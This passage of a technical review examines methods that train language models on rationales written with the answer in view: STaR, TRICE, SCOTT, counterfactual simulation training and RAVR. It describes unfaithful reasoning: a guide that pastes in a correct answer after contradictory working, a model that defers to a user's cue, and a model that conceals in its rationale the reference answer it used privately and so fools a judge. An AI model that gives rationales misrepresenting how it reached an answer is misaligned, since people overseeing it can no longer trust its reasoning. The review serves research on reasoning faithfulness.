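How quickly the hinted rationale drops out depends on the question. Most of the tasks had 150 training questions, and training took 500 batches of 32, so the model tried each question about 107 times. If its success rate on a question stayed at 5%, the hinted rationale would have a 0.4% chance of still being in use at the end of training. At 1%, the chance would be about a third. The model may therefore train on hinted text throughout for the hardest questions. Each update also makes that text more probable,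 so the model may eventually write it from the question alone, and TRICE would then accept it as the model's own. TRICE moves training towards rationales the current model can produce without a hint, but the model may have learned some of them from hinted text.

For GSM8K, Phan and colleagues left the answer out of the starting prompt too, because including it led to "slower convergence and worse results". They suggest that a prompt with the answer may sometimes encourage untrustworthy explanations. This is the paper's most direct evidence about hints, since only the starting rationales changed. The result is striking because the model tried each GSM8K question about 86 times and so had many chances to replace a bad start. They don't report how much worse the results were.

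TRICE also has a version that learns from failed attempts. It estimates the model's success rate, β, from the other questions in the batch. When a new rationale is correct, it multiplies the update by 1 − β. When a new rationale is wrong, it trains the model toward the stored rationale at full weight and away from the wrong one with weight β. At a success rate of 90%, a success has a tenth of its normal effect, and a failure has a large effect. This adjustment, called a control variate, makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

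### The guide that pasted in the answer

Phan and colleagues also tried using reweighted wake-sleep to train a guide, a version of the model that sees both the question and the answer, to sample from the exact posterior. The guide writes several rationales for a question, and each correct one receives a weight proportional to p(r | x) / q(r | x, y), the kind of correction that STaR leaves out. Both the model and the guide then train on the weighted rationales. In principle, this should teach the guide to write rationales that end in the right answer and that the ordinary model could plausibly have written.

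In some runs, the rationales instead shrank to nothing. The weight of a rationale is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word). When the guide and the model differ, most factors are slightly below 1, balanced on average by rare large ones that a small sample usually misses. If a typical factor were 0.98, a rationale of 20 tokens would have a weight of about 0.67, and one of 100 tokens about 0.13. Short rationales therefore got more weight unless they were much less likely to be correct, so the model and the guide both learned to write shorter and shorter rationales.

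Phan and colleagues could sometimes prevent this with careful initialization and tuning of the learning rate. The guide then learned to imitate the ordinary model's reasoning almost to the end and give the correct answer, whether or not it followed from that reasoning. The $70,000 profit on a renovated house came from such a guide. In the problem, Josh buys the house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The guide calculates the new value as 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, and so gets a loss, but then gives the correct profit as its answer. The ordinary model writes nearly the same working and answers with the loss.

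A guide that reasoned backwards from the correct answer could have found and corrected the mistake. A profit of $70,000 on costs of $130,000 means that the house is now worth $200,000, which is $120,000 more than Josh paid. The $120,000 in the working is therefore the increase in value, not the new value.

Measurements that Phan and colleagues made in one run confirm that the guide was not doing this. They found a divergence between the guide and the ordinary model of 0.61 nats before the final-answer section and 42.5 nats within it. The divergence is the average, over text the guide writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the text is under the guide than under the ordinary model. The reasoning as a whole was therefore typically only 1.8 times more probable under the guide, while the final-answer section was roughly 3 billion billion times more probable. After writing that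 reasoning, the ordinary model would practically never have given that answer.

Backward reasoning would have produced the opposite pattern. The guide would have written steps that the ordinary model rarely writes, so the divergence between them would have been large in the reasoning. Those steps would have led to the correct answer, so the divergence would have been small at the answer.

This failure is a more serious problem for hinted training than STaR's hint short-cutting, because Phan and colleagues had included the weights meant to correct for the hint. A pasted answer has a tiny absolute weight, but reweighted wake-sleep compares the rationales for a question only with one another, so when all of them end in pasted answers, they still share the full weight. An outcome filter would also keep the house example. However, the result comes from a guide trained this way, and Phan and colleagues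 did not make the same measurement on a model that simply had the answer in its prompt.

### Comparing TRICE with STaR

Phan and colleagues tested the methods on a medium-size version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a sequence of vectors placed before the question. The table gives accuracy when the model always writes its most probable next token. For methods that use rationales, training of the soft prompt started from examples the model had written itself, except in the row for human-written rationales.

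| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts per question | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE with the control variate | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| Answers alone, no rationales | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Human-written rationales | not tested | 58.6% |

TRICE beat STaR by 10.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 21.2 on GSM8K, but the methods differ in much more than their use of hints. STaR generates only the most probable rationale for each question, while TRICE samples at temperature 1, which gives more varied text. STaR also trains repeatedly on a fixed set of rationales before it generates new ones. By the end of the last round, its training loss was below 0.01 on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so the model had practically memorized those rationales and would generate the same ones again.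 STaR had no correct rationale for 8.4% of the training questions on BIG-Bench Hard and 19.8% on GSM8K, compared with 1.2% on both for TRICE.

The control variate accounts for 5 of the 10.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard. More than a third of those 5 points came from one task, a puzzle about who is lying, where the control variate raised accuracy from 51% to 99%.

TRICE also used hints on BIG-Bench Hard, where its starting rationales came from the same hinted prompt that STaR used for its retries. On GSM8K, it isn't clear that STaR used hints at all. Phan and colleagues write that STaR's retries came from the same guide as TRICE's starting rationales, which on GSM8K the model generated without the answer. They don't report a run of STaR without its rationalization step, which would have helped isolate the effect of hints.

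Rejection sampling, which never uses a hint, is a slightly closer comparison. It samples four rationales per question and trains on the correct ones. It scored about the same as STaR on BIG-Bench Hard and 24.4 points higher on GSM8K. Which method did better varied by task. Rejection sampling scored 48% to STaR's 85% on recognizing geometric shapes, but 77% to STaR's 52% on counting objects. Since the methods also differ in temperature and number of attempts, none of these gaps isolates the effect of the hint. In Phan and colleagues' final GSM8K scores, rejection sampling beats TRICE by 3.2 points, although they say that TRICE outperforms it. TRICE did learn the training questions much faster.

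The scores are also weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on answers alone beat STaR and came within 2.4 points of the better version of TRICE. Phan and colleagues state that they did not formally evaluate the quality of the rationales. In one of their examples, a fruit stand sells plums, apples and loquats. The loquats are the cheapest, and the plums cost less than the apples. The trained model writes that apples cost more than plums "but less than loquat", then correctly answers that plums are the second-most expensive. Its rationale contradicts the question and implies that apples are second. TRICE can store and train on a rationale like this because it checks only the final answer.

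### Why ReST-EM has no hints

Singh and colleagues tested their method, ReST-EM, on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) and beginner-level programming problems, using several sizes of PaLM 2. The model sees only the question and writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. ReST-EM checks these against the known answer or a set of test cases and keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. It then fine-tunes the original model on the solutions it kept, and the fine-tuned model writes the next set.

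Singh and colleagues describe STaR's rationalization as an alternative to sampling at a higher temperature and report that in preliminary experiments it led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions". That sentence is the only published evidence. They give no rates and don't describe the hint prompt, the model or how they judged the reasoning. Their report is credible because they had a practical reason to want the step to work, but it doesn't show how large the problem was or whether a better prompt would have fixed it.

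Without hints, the model produced at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems, so roughly a third contributed nothing. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied this gap on GSM8K and MATH in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. They found that self-training data contained too few hard problems, and that accuracy on GSM8K rose when they added a reference solution for each question their model had failed. They propose several kinds of help for such questions, including the bare answer and a full worked solution. They think a worked solution gives the model more to follow, making it less likely to invent reasoning for a problem it doesn't understand.

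Both Google teams also found that a model learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. On GSM8K, TRICE beat training on human rationales by 16.1 points. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on human text may teach a model more about how people express their reasoning than about the reasoning itself. Singh and colleagues made a fairer comparison on MATH, using one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so questions, and training on the model's own solutions still worked better. They suspect that these solutions are closer to what the model would normally write.

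This favors rationales that a model can produce without seeing the answer, though that need not be the model being trained. The small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the questions. The large model wrote those solutions without seeing the answers.

### Hints or temperature

Zelikman and colleagues had reported almost the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found. GPT-J's reasoning got worse when they replaced hints with extra sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. ReST-EM samples at 0.7 and TRICE at 1, yet both methods improved the models they trained. Neither team compared hints and temperature under matched conditions, so the disagreement may come from differences in the models and tasks they used.

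Phan and colleagues favor model size as an explanation. They also found bad rationales that reached correct answers, but the model still improved on most tasks, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote good rationales more often from the start. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 2% of its attempts, only 29% of the attempts that pass the filter are sound, but the share rises to 93% if it reasons soundly on 40%. GPT-J solved 3.1% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems before training, so random sampling would have given it many bad rationales.

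A stronger model may also get worse results from hints. Few of GPT-J's hinted rationales for GSM8K reached the training set. A larger model is probably better at ending on the number it has been given, so more of its hinted rationales would pass the filter, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

The tasks also differ. Zelikman and colleagues saw the harm from higher temperature most clearly in addition, where each sum has only one correct scratchpad and a single random digit makes it wrong. A competition problem can be solved and worded in many correct ways, so some randomness does less harm and may produce a new approach. MATH answers are also hard to guess, so a hint weakens the outcome filter more there than on a multiple-choice test.

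Later experiments fit the task explanation better than the model-size explanation. Koh and colleagues used models of about the same size throughout but dropped hints only for mathematics. The 2026 distillation study by Lee, Lee and colleagues found a similar split between tasks with Qwen3-8B, which is far more capable than GPT-J.

In *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, a different team (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) ran the controlled comparison that the Google papers lack, but only on multiple-choice questions. They kept the training loop the same and changed only the source of the rationales. One version let the model make one attempt from the question alone, another allowed up to five, a third was STaR, and the last gave the model a hint on every question, including those it could have solved without one. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on three tests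 of science and general knowledge.

The version with hints on every question reached the highest accuracy. STaR always kept more rationales, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result. The hint included an instruction that the reasoning should "explain and justify" the given answer, much like the instruction that did the most damage in the mathematics study. Lee, Kveton and colleagues acknowledge the train-inference mismatch and accept it in return for more correct rationales. They also justify the method with a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound holds for rationales from any source, so it doesn't favor hinted ones. As stated, it is an average of log-probabilities, which can't be above zero, while the expected reward can't be below zero.

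Lee, Kveton and colleagues measured accuracy and length, not whether the reasoning was sound. Their one example is a question about how a broken bone heals, with instructions to discuss all four options in order. Before training, the model does so and wrongly picks "adaptation". After training on hinted rationales, it brings up cell division in its second sentence, argues for it, and never mentions the other three options. The answer is now correct, and they present the shorter text as better reasoning. But the model no longer follows the instruction to compare the options, and a model given the answer as a hint has no need to compare them.

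## SCOTT and counterfactual training, which tie the answer to the rationale

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes training text for a smaller one (the student). A developer who has the answers can show them to the teacher for every question, whereas STaR shows the model only the answers to questions it failed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT* (Self-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Distillation), tried to fix two faults in this arrangement: teachers write rationales that don't support the answer, and students learn to answer without using the rationale.

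The teacher's prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by the new question and its correct answer, and the teacher continues with an explanation. When training the student, Wang and colleagues put that explanation before the answer. The teacher never produces its own answer, so an outcome filter would have nothing to check.

### Empty rationales and the student's shortcut

Wang and colleagues first read 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Their examples come from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts. GPT-3's rationale for why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone only restated that it can't. Its rationale for why petroleum-derived products sometimes enclose material from an aloe plant was that plants are made of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms.

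Training does little to make a student use text like this. The student predicts the answer from both the question and the rationale, and relying on either one lowers its loss equally. Many datasets contain surface patterns that link questions to answers, and a student that learns them can write something that looks like a rationale and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

Better accuracy after distillation doesn't rule this out. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) gave a teacher the correct answers and trained three small students on its rationales, placed either before or after the answer. All three students did better on all three tests when the rationale came after the answer, where it can't help the student work out the answer. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% without rationales, 67.2% with them first and 70.9% with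 them last. It still scored 69.6% when they shuffled the words of the trailing rationales. Rationales can therefore improve a student simply by adding relevant words to its training data.

### Contrastive decoding

Under greedy decoding, a teacher writes the most probable token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead calculate each token's probability twice, once with the correct answer y in the prompt and once with a replacement y′, which is either a wrong answer or an empty string. If x is the question and s is the rationale so far, the gain for a token t is

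G(t) = log [ q(t | x, y, s) / q(t | x, y′, s) ]

The teacher then writes the token with the highest value of

log q(t | x, y, s) + G(t)

The first term keeps the text fluent, and the second favors tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. Together they rank tokens by q(t | x, y, s)² / q(t | x, y′, s).

One question in *SCOTT* is whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat, and the correct answer is no. Suppose the teacher has written "The European wildcat is" and must choose between "a" and "not". The probabilities below are invented, and the scores come from the squared ratio.

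| Next word | Probability if told "no" | Probability if told "yes" | Score for "no" against "yes" | Score for "yes" against "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.20 | 0.006 |

Greedy decoding would choose "a" and might continue with a general remark about wildcats. Contrastive decoding chooses "not", which is eight times as likely when the answer is no. The paper's rationale is that the wildcat is not a predator of the jackrabbit, so the jackrabbit does not fear it.

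### The counterfactual objective

The last column of the table shows what happens if the teacher receives the wrong answer as if it were correct. It now chooses "a" and can write that the wildcat is a predator of the jackrabbit and a threat to it. Wang and colleagues use such rationales to train the student. They insert the false rationale r′ as if the student had written it, and train the student to give the wrong answer y′ that follows from it. The full loss is

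L = − log P(r, y | x) − log P(y′ | x, r′)

The first term is ordinary distillation, in which the student learns to write the teacher's rationale and then the correct answer. The second term applies only to the answer, so the student does not learn to write false rationales. In the example, the student must answer "no" after one rationale and "yes" after the other, which it can't do from the question alone.

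A tag marks each training example as factual or counterfactual, to avoid confusing the student about its task. In principle, the student could follow the rationale only when it sees the counterfactual tag and keep using the shortcut otherwise.

The objective also does not directly control how the student chooses its rationale. A student could settle on "no" after reading the question, write a rationale for "no", and then take its final answer from that rationale. Changing the rationale would change the answer, but the rationale would still be post-hoc. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) raises the same concern and warns that settling on an answer first can make the rationales worse. Not every distilled model seems to do this. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), distilled reasoning models changed their initial answer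 after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for other models.

### Measuring faithfulness by prediction

Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, as the teacher because they needed access to token probabilities. The student was a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, CREAK (true-or-false claims about particular people, places and things) and QASC (eight-option questions that require combining facts).

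SCOTT measures faithfulness by simulatability, or how much a rationale helps an observer predict the student's answer. The observer, a smaller T5 model, predicts the answer with and without the rationale, and the score is the difference in its accuracy, in percentage points. A student whose answers don't depend on its rationales should score low, because the rationales won't help the observer much.

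The measure comes from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which added a correction for rationales that give the answer away. It separates rationales that let the observer predict the answer without seeing the question from those that don't, calculates the gain in the observer's accuracy for each group, and averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 rationales give the answer away and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other ten lower it by 10. The average gain across all 100 is 17 points, but the corrected score is 5.

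Wang and colleagues use the name of the corrected measure, but their printed formula is the plain difference. If they calculated it that way, a student could score well by ending each rationale with a sentence that states the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated that even human explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA.

### Results for faithfulness and accuracy

The table gives the simulatability that Wang and colleagues reported for students trained on different rationales. The contrastive rows use a wrong answer as the replacement, which generally gave better results than an empty string.

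| Training rationales | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.7 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 43.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 10.6 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 41.4 |
| Contrastive decoding | 16.0 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 42.7 |
| Contrastive decoding and counterfactual objective | 17.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

The full method scored 4 to 10 points higher than greedy decoding. The counterfactual objective always helped when the rationales came from contrastive decoding. With greedy rationales, it helped on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA but slightly lowered the score on the other two tests. The difference may arise because a vague rationale for a wrong answer gives the student little to follow.

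Accuracy changed less:

| Training rationales | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.7% | 63.6% | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 75.2% | 61.5% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| Contrastive decoding | 75.3% | 60.6% | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| Contrastive decoding and counterfactual objective | 75.4% | 60.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |

Wang and colleagues call these accuracies comparable, which is fair for CommonsenseQA but less so for QASC, where the full method scored 5.1 points below training on human rationales. They suggest that human rationales fit the answers less well, so the student learns to ignore them and exploit surface patterns. That doesn't account for the QASC result, because human rationales there were more consistent with the answers than greedy ones. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, as one would expect if they are better at answering from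 the question alone. No student was trained on answers without rationales, so the experiment can't show whether the rationales improved accuracy at all.

Wang and colleagues also replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale at random and had the student answer again. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the student trained on human rationales, 12.3 for the one trained on greedy rationales, and 61 for the one trained with the full method. The last student evidently relied on its rationales outside the counterfactual examples too.

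But a fall of 61 points leaves the student's accuracy at about 14%, below the 20% expected from blind guessing. If the damage had only removed useful information, the student could still have answered some items from the question alone, so the garbled text seems to have disrupted it. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write shuffled rationales before its answers, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 34.6%, compared with 63.1% without rationales. Sensitivity to damaged text therefore doesn't prove that a student was reasoning with the intact text.

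In the opposite test, Wang and colleagues replaced the student's rationales with ones the teacher had written from the correct answer. The full method's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 24.6 points, to 100%. They take this as evidence that a developer can correct a faithful student by correcting its rationales. A perfect score also suggests that the teacher's rationales revealed the answers. The student may have learned to pick out a rationale's conclusion, which is useful for consistency but requires much less than following an argument.

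### Sound or only informative

Contrastive decoding favors text that is informative about the answer, as the formula shows. Adding up G over a whole rationale gives log [ q(r | x, y) / q(r | x, y′) ]. If the hinted distribution matched the exact posterior, Bayes' rule would turn this into

log [ p(y | x, r) / p(y′ | x, r) ] − log [ p(y | x) / p(y′ | x) ]

This measures how far the rationale shifts the teacher's estimated odds from the wrong answer to the right one, but not whether the steps are true. The counterfactual data also show this, since the method produces one rationale in which the wildcat preys on the jackrabbit and another in which it doesn't.

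Human ratings of 100 StrategyQA rationales confirm the gain in informativeness. Compared with greedy decoding, using a wrong answer as the contrast raised the share of rationales that added new information from 65% to 82% and the share that supported the answer from 48% to 63%. Agreement among the three raters was only fair, and Wang and colleagues did not ask them whether the rationales were true.

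More informative text is sometimes also more accurate. To explain why the writer Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, the greedy teacher called him a Hindu, which points to the wrong answer, while the contrastive teacher correctly called him an atheist. But when explaining why a dozen pickles would not help with high blood pressure, the contrastive teacher gave 2,400 mg as the recommended daily intake of sodium and said that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. The figure for pickles is much too low, and because it is only a fifth of the recommended intake, it doesn't support the conclusion. Wang and colleagues list this example among the cases where raters preferred contrastive decoding.

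Contrastive decoding may also produce rationales that are harder to write without the answer. When an empty string replaces the answer, the denominator of G is roughly the probability that the teacher would write the text without seeing the answer. Dividing by it penalizes text that the teacher would be likely to write anyway. The importance weights that STaR omits would favor such text.

This could matter in mathematics, which Wang and colleagues did not test. In a distillation study, Lee and colleagues compared training on rationales written with the answer in view (hinted) and without it (unhinted), and found that hinted rationales did harm even when a different model had written them. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on hinted rationales from an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 78.9% on MATH-500, compared with 85.7% for one trained on unhinted rationales.

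Much of it came from stating the answer early. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on hinted rationales that stated the answer early, it scored 64.2%. Deleting the one line in each rationale where the answer first appeared raised the score to 88.8%. Tokens that name the correct answer are likely to have a high G, so contrastive decoding could make these lines more common.

### Teaching the student to repair a rationale

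*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a student to answer after a correct rationale and to rewrite an incorrect one, whereas SCOTT trains its student to follow an incorrect rationale to a wrong answer.

They also give less weight to examples with a high value of Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|, where Lᵣ is the student's loss on the rationale and Lₐ is its loss on the answer. This sum is twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for less if the student finds either part hard to predict. This may filter out bad rationales but could also reduce the influence of hard questions.

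Xie and colleagues tested SCOTT as a baseline on BIG-Bench Hard, where it did much worse than the original paper would suggest. A LLaMA2-7B student scored 43.1% with SCOTT, 58.5% with plain distillation and 69.8% with their own method. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 31.9%, 72.5% and 75.2%. They call their teacher, GPT-3.5, a black box and describe the SCOTT baseline only in terms of counterfactual data, so it may not have included contrastive decoding. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that SCOTT loses only a little accuracy on other tasks.

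ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged that 81.2% of the rationales from Xie and colleagues' student model supported its answers, compared with 74.2% for plain distillation. The comparison did not include SCOTT, so it remains unclear whether SCOTT's lower accuracy came with more faithful rationales.

*CASE* (2026) still uses counterfactual reasoning. It prompts a model with a question and its answer, and asks for reasoning that leads to a different answer. It uses the same prompt to build training data and to evaluate the trained model, so good scores may partly reflect training on this kind of text.

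### Counterfactual Simulation Training

The most developed recent form of the idea changes the question instead of the rationale. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for rationales that help an observer predict the model's answer to a related question, called a counterfactual. They build counterfactuals in two ways.

In the simpler version, Hase and Potts add a cue to a two-option question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one answer. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue. They use six cues in training and reserve six others for testing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the training cues changed the answers of the open model gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time. In the other version, a language model writes a new question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different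 substance. Hase and Potts keep only new questions on which the trained model and the observer disagree, so the observer can't succeed by assuming that the model would give the same answer it would.

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The model answers the original question, with a rationale, and the counterfactual.
2. An observer model reads the original question, rationale and answer, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual. The rationale counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
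3. The untrained version of the model rewrites unfaithful rationales, with up to ten attempts to produce one that leads the observer to the right prediction.
4. The model trains toward faithful rationales and away from unfaithful ones.

With r⁺ and y⁺ for a faithful rationale and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ for an unfaithful pair, the loss is

− R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. The weight R is higher when the rationale changes whether the observer predicts correctly, compared with an observer that sees only the original answer.

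The reward does not depend on whether the model resists the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband had saved, adding that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answers no on the grounds that the offense is minor. After training, it still answers no, but it writes that the act was inconsiderate. It adds that it would normally answer yes and is deferring to the user's opinion, so an observer can tell what it would have said without the cue.

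For cues, the gains were large. Hase and Potts score the observer by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it catches and the share of other answers it correctly clears. This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task behind e-SNLI, the observer caught 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. An observer without the rationale did not improve, so the gain came from the rationale. The method also worked with unfamiliar cues and usually lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

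Training helped much less with the model-written questions. On SNLI, having the rationale improved the observer's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points after. On two of the four datasets, prediction improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict, and on MMLU it did not improve at all. Hase and Potts suggest that the model can't predict which features of the question will change, so it can't determine what to explain. Training on cues did not help with model-written questions, nor did training on model-written questions help with cues.

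Cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment labeling it incorrect, were another weak point. With Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% for ordinary cues but only from 53% to 57% for these, even though the model fitted the training examples perfectly.

Any such result also depends on the observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five observers of varying strength to evaluate models trained in a different way to explain their behavior. The trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior were often wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains without an observer by trying to make information about the answer pass through the rationale.

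Hase and Potts did not design their method for answer-conditioned training data. Some of their cues leak an answer, but the model sees the cue while answering and learns to acknowledge its influence. A student trained on a teacher's hinted rationales has no hint in its prompt when someone uses it, so it has no cue to acknowledge. If it settles on an answer early, it does so based on the question and what it learned in training. The model-written questions come closer to testing for this, and the method achieved least on them.

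## RAVR and other uses of the reference answer in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own attempts, and developers normally use the reference answer only to grade them. Lin and colleagues designed RAVR (Reference-Answer-guided Variational Reasoning), in which the model also sees the answer while writing some of its rationales. Training then makes the reasoning it writes without the answer more like those rationales.

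### When every attempt fails

Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. This happens to 92% of groups on a question that the model solves 1% of the time.

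*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO's average update is the gradient of log p(y | x) multiplied by a factor that approaches zero as the model's success rate does. TRICE's objective has the same gradient without that factor. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar weighting for both GRPO and rejection sampling, and describes it as a bias towards easier questions. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from questions it never solves.

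*ExPO* (2025) applies STaR's remedy to reinforcement learning. When the initial model is too weak to give GRPO anything to learn from, *ExPO* uses the model's own explanations of the answer as the first positive examples. These are meant to be examples the model might plausibly have written without seeing the answer. Showing it the answer makes successful examples easier to get, but doesn't guarantee that they meet this aim.

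### What the theorem proves

Lin and colleagues start from the idea in cognitive science that explaining a known answer tends to be easier than finding an unknown one. Someone who knows the answer can notice errors, stop once the reasoning is complete, or work backwards from it.

To formalize this, they let s(r) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer after rationale r. Its mean over question-only rationales, m, is the model's overall chance of success. Conditioning on the answer by Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each rationale by s(r)/m, so the mean of s becomes

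E[s²] / m = m + Var(s) / m

The variance can't be negative, so the mean never falls. If every rationale leads to the answer equally often, the variance is zero and conditioning changes nothing. If each rationale either always or never leads to the answer, the variance is m(1 − m) and the new mean is 1.

The mathematics is correct, but s measures only whether a rationale leads to the answer, so the result supports a weaker conclusion about reasoning than Lin and colleagues' claim that conditioning makes sound reasoning more likely. In the invented example with sound, vague and wrong rationales, conditioning raises the mean of s from 18.5% to 31%, but only 11% of the resulting rationales are sound.

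The theorem also concerns the exact posterior, while RAVR uses the hinted distribution. RAVR's model first generates private reasoning about the question and the answer, then writes a rationale. Lin and colleagues average over this reasoning and set the result equal to the posterior. But this average is the hinted distribution, which need not equal the posterior.

### Rewarding improvement

RAVR's training objective does not depend on that equality. For any distribution q of hinted rationales,

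log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, r)] − KL(q(r | x, y) ‖ p(r | x))

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of the gap between hinted and ordinary text that showed the problem with TRICE's guide. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between the two sides of the bound is the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior. If q approximates the posterior poorly, the bound is therefore valid but loose, and raising a loose bound may not make the model more accurate.

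Lin and colleagues modify both terms. Training on a question works as follows:

1. The model writes rationales from the question alone, and others with the answer in its prompt.
2. After each rationale, the program adds "The answer is" and the reference answer, and calculates the answer's log-probability given only the question and that rationale.
3. A hinted rationale earns a reward equal to the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the average for the question-only rationales. If it does no better than the average, the reward is zero.
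4. GRPO makes hinted rationales with high rewards more probable, while a KL penalty pulls the hinted and question-only distributions together. The penalty counts each rationale in proportion to its reward, so an unhelpful one has no pull.

The model also continues to train on its question-only reasoning. The same network writes both kinds of rationale, and only the prompt differs.

Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 2% after every question-only rationale. A hinted rationale that raises it to 40% gets a reward of log 20, or about 3.0. One that simply states the answer might raise it to 99% and get 3.9. Because the reward is higher for stating the answer, the KL penalty has to discourage this. It should do so when the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, because the question-only model would almost never write that answer at that point.

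But the divergence can shrink either because the hinted rationales become more like ordinary ones or because the ordinary ones become more like the hinted ones, including in any jumps to unsupported conclusions. Lin and colleagues found that the divergence fluctuated early in training and then gradually fell. They interpret the fall as a transfer of reasoning ability, but either change would produce it.

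### The 50 failed questions

To motivate the method, Lin and colleagues collected 50 questions from the general reasoning dataset CrossThink-QA that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts. They then gave the model the answers and had it write rationales. GPT-5 judged more than half of these rationales to be correct and free of obvious traces of the answer.

This is good evidence that the model can write a presentable argument for many answers it can't find, but not that it could have written the argument unaided. For the second criterion, the judge was told to look for traces such as "I know the answer is X", so a rationale could pass by leaving them out.

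The only example in the paper is a question about which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant produces. Without the answer, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric plants and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. When given geothermal as the answer, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric plants and 60–70% or more for geothermal.

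Lin and colleagues consider the second set of estimates more accurate. If they are right, training on those estimates could correct a false belief, though this would improve the model's knowledge more than its reasoning. But the model changed its figures after seeing the answer, and a wrong answer might have changed them too, since SCOTT's teacher wrote supporting rationales for whichever answer it received. Lin and colleagues report no test with wrong answers, which would have shown whether the hint helps the model remember facts or only leads it to adjust its figures to fit the answer.

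In this example, the model is much more candid in its private thinking than in the rationale. In the thinking, it names the reference answer and writes that it needs to "figure out why". It leaves this out of the rationale and writes near the end, "I verify that geothermal's capacity factor is indeed the highest", but the rationale contains no check beyond the same rough estimates. GPT-5 judged that the rationale showed no signs of relying on the answer.

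### Reasoning written as a discovery

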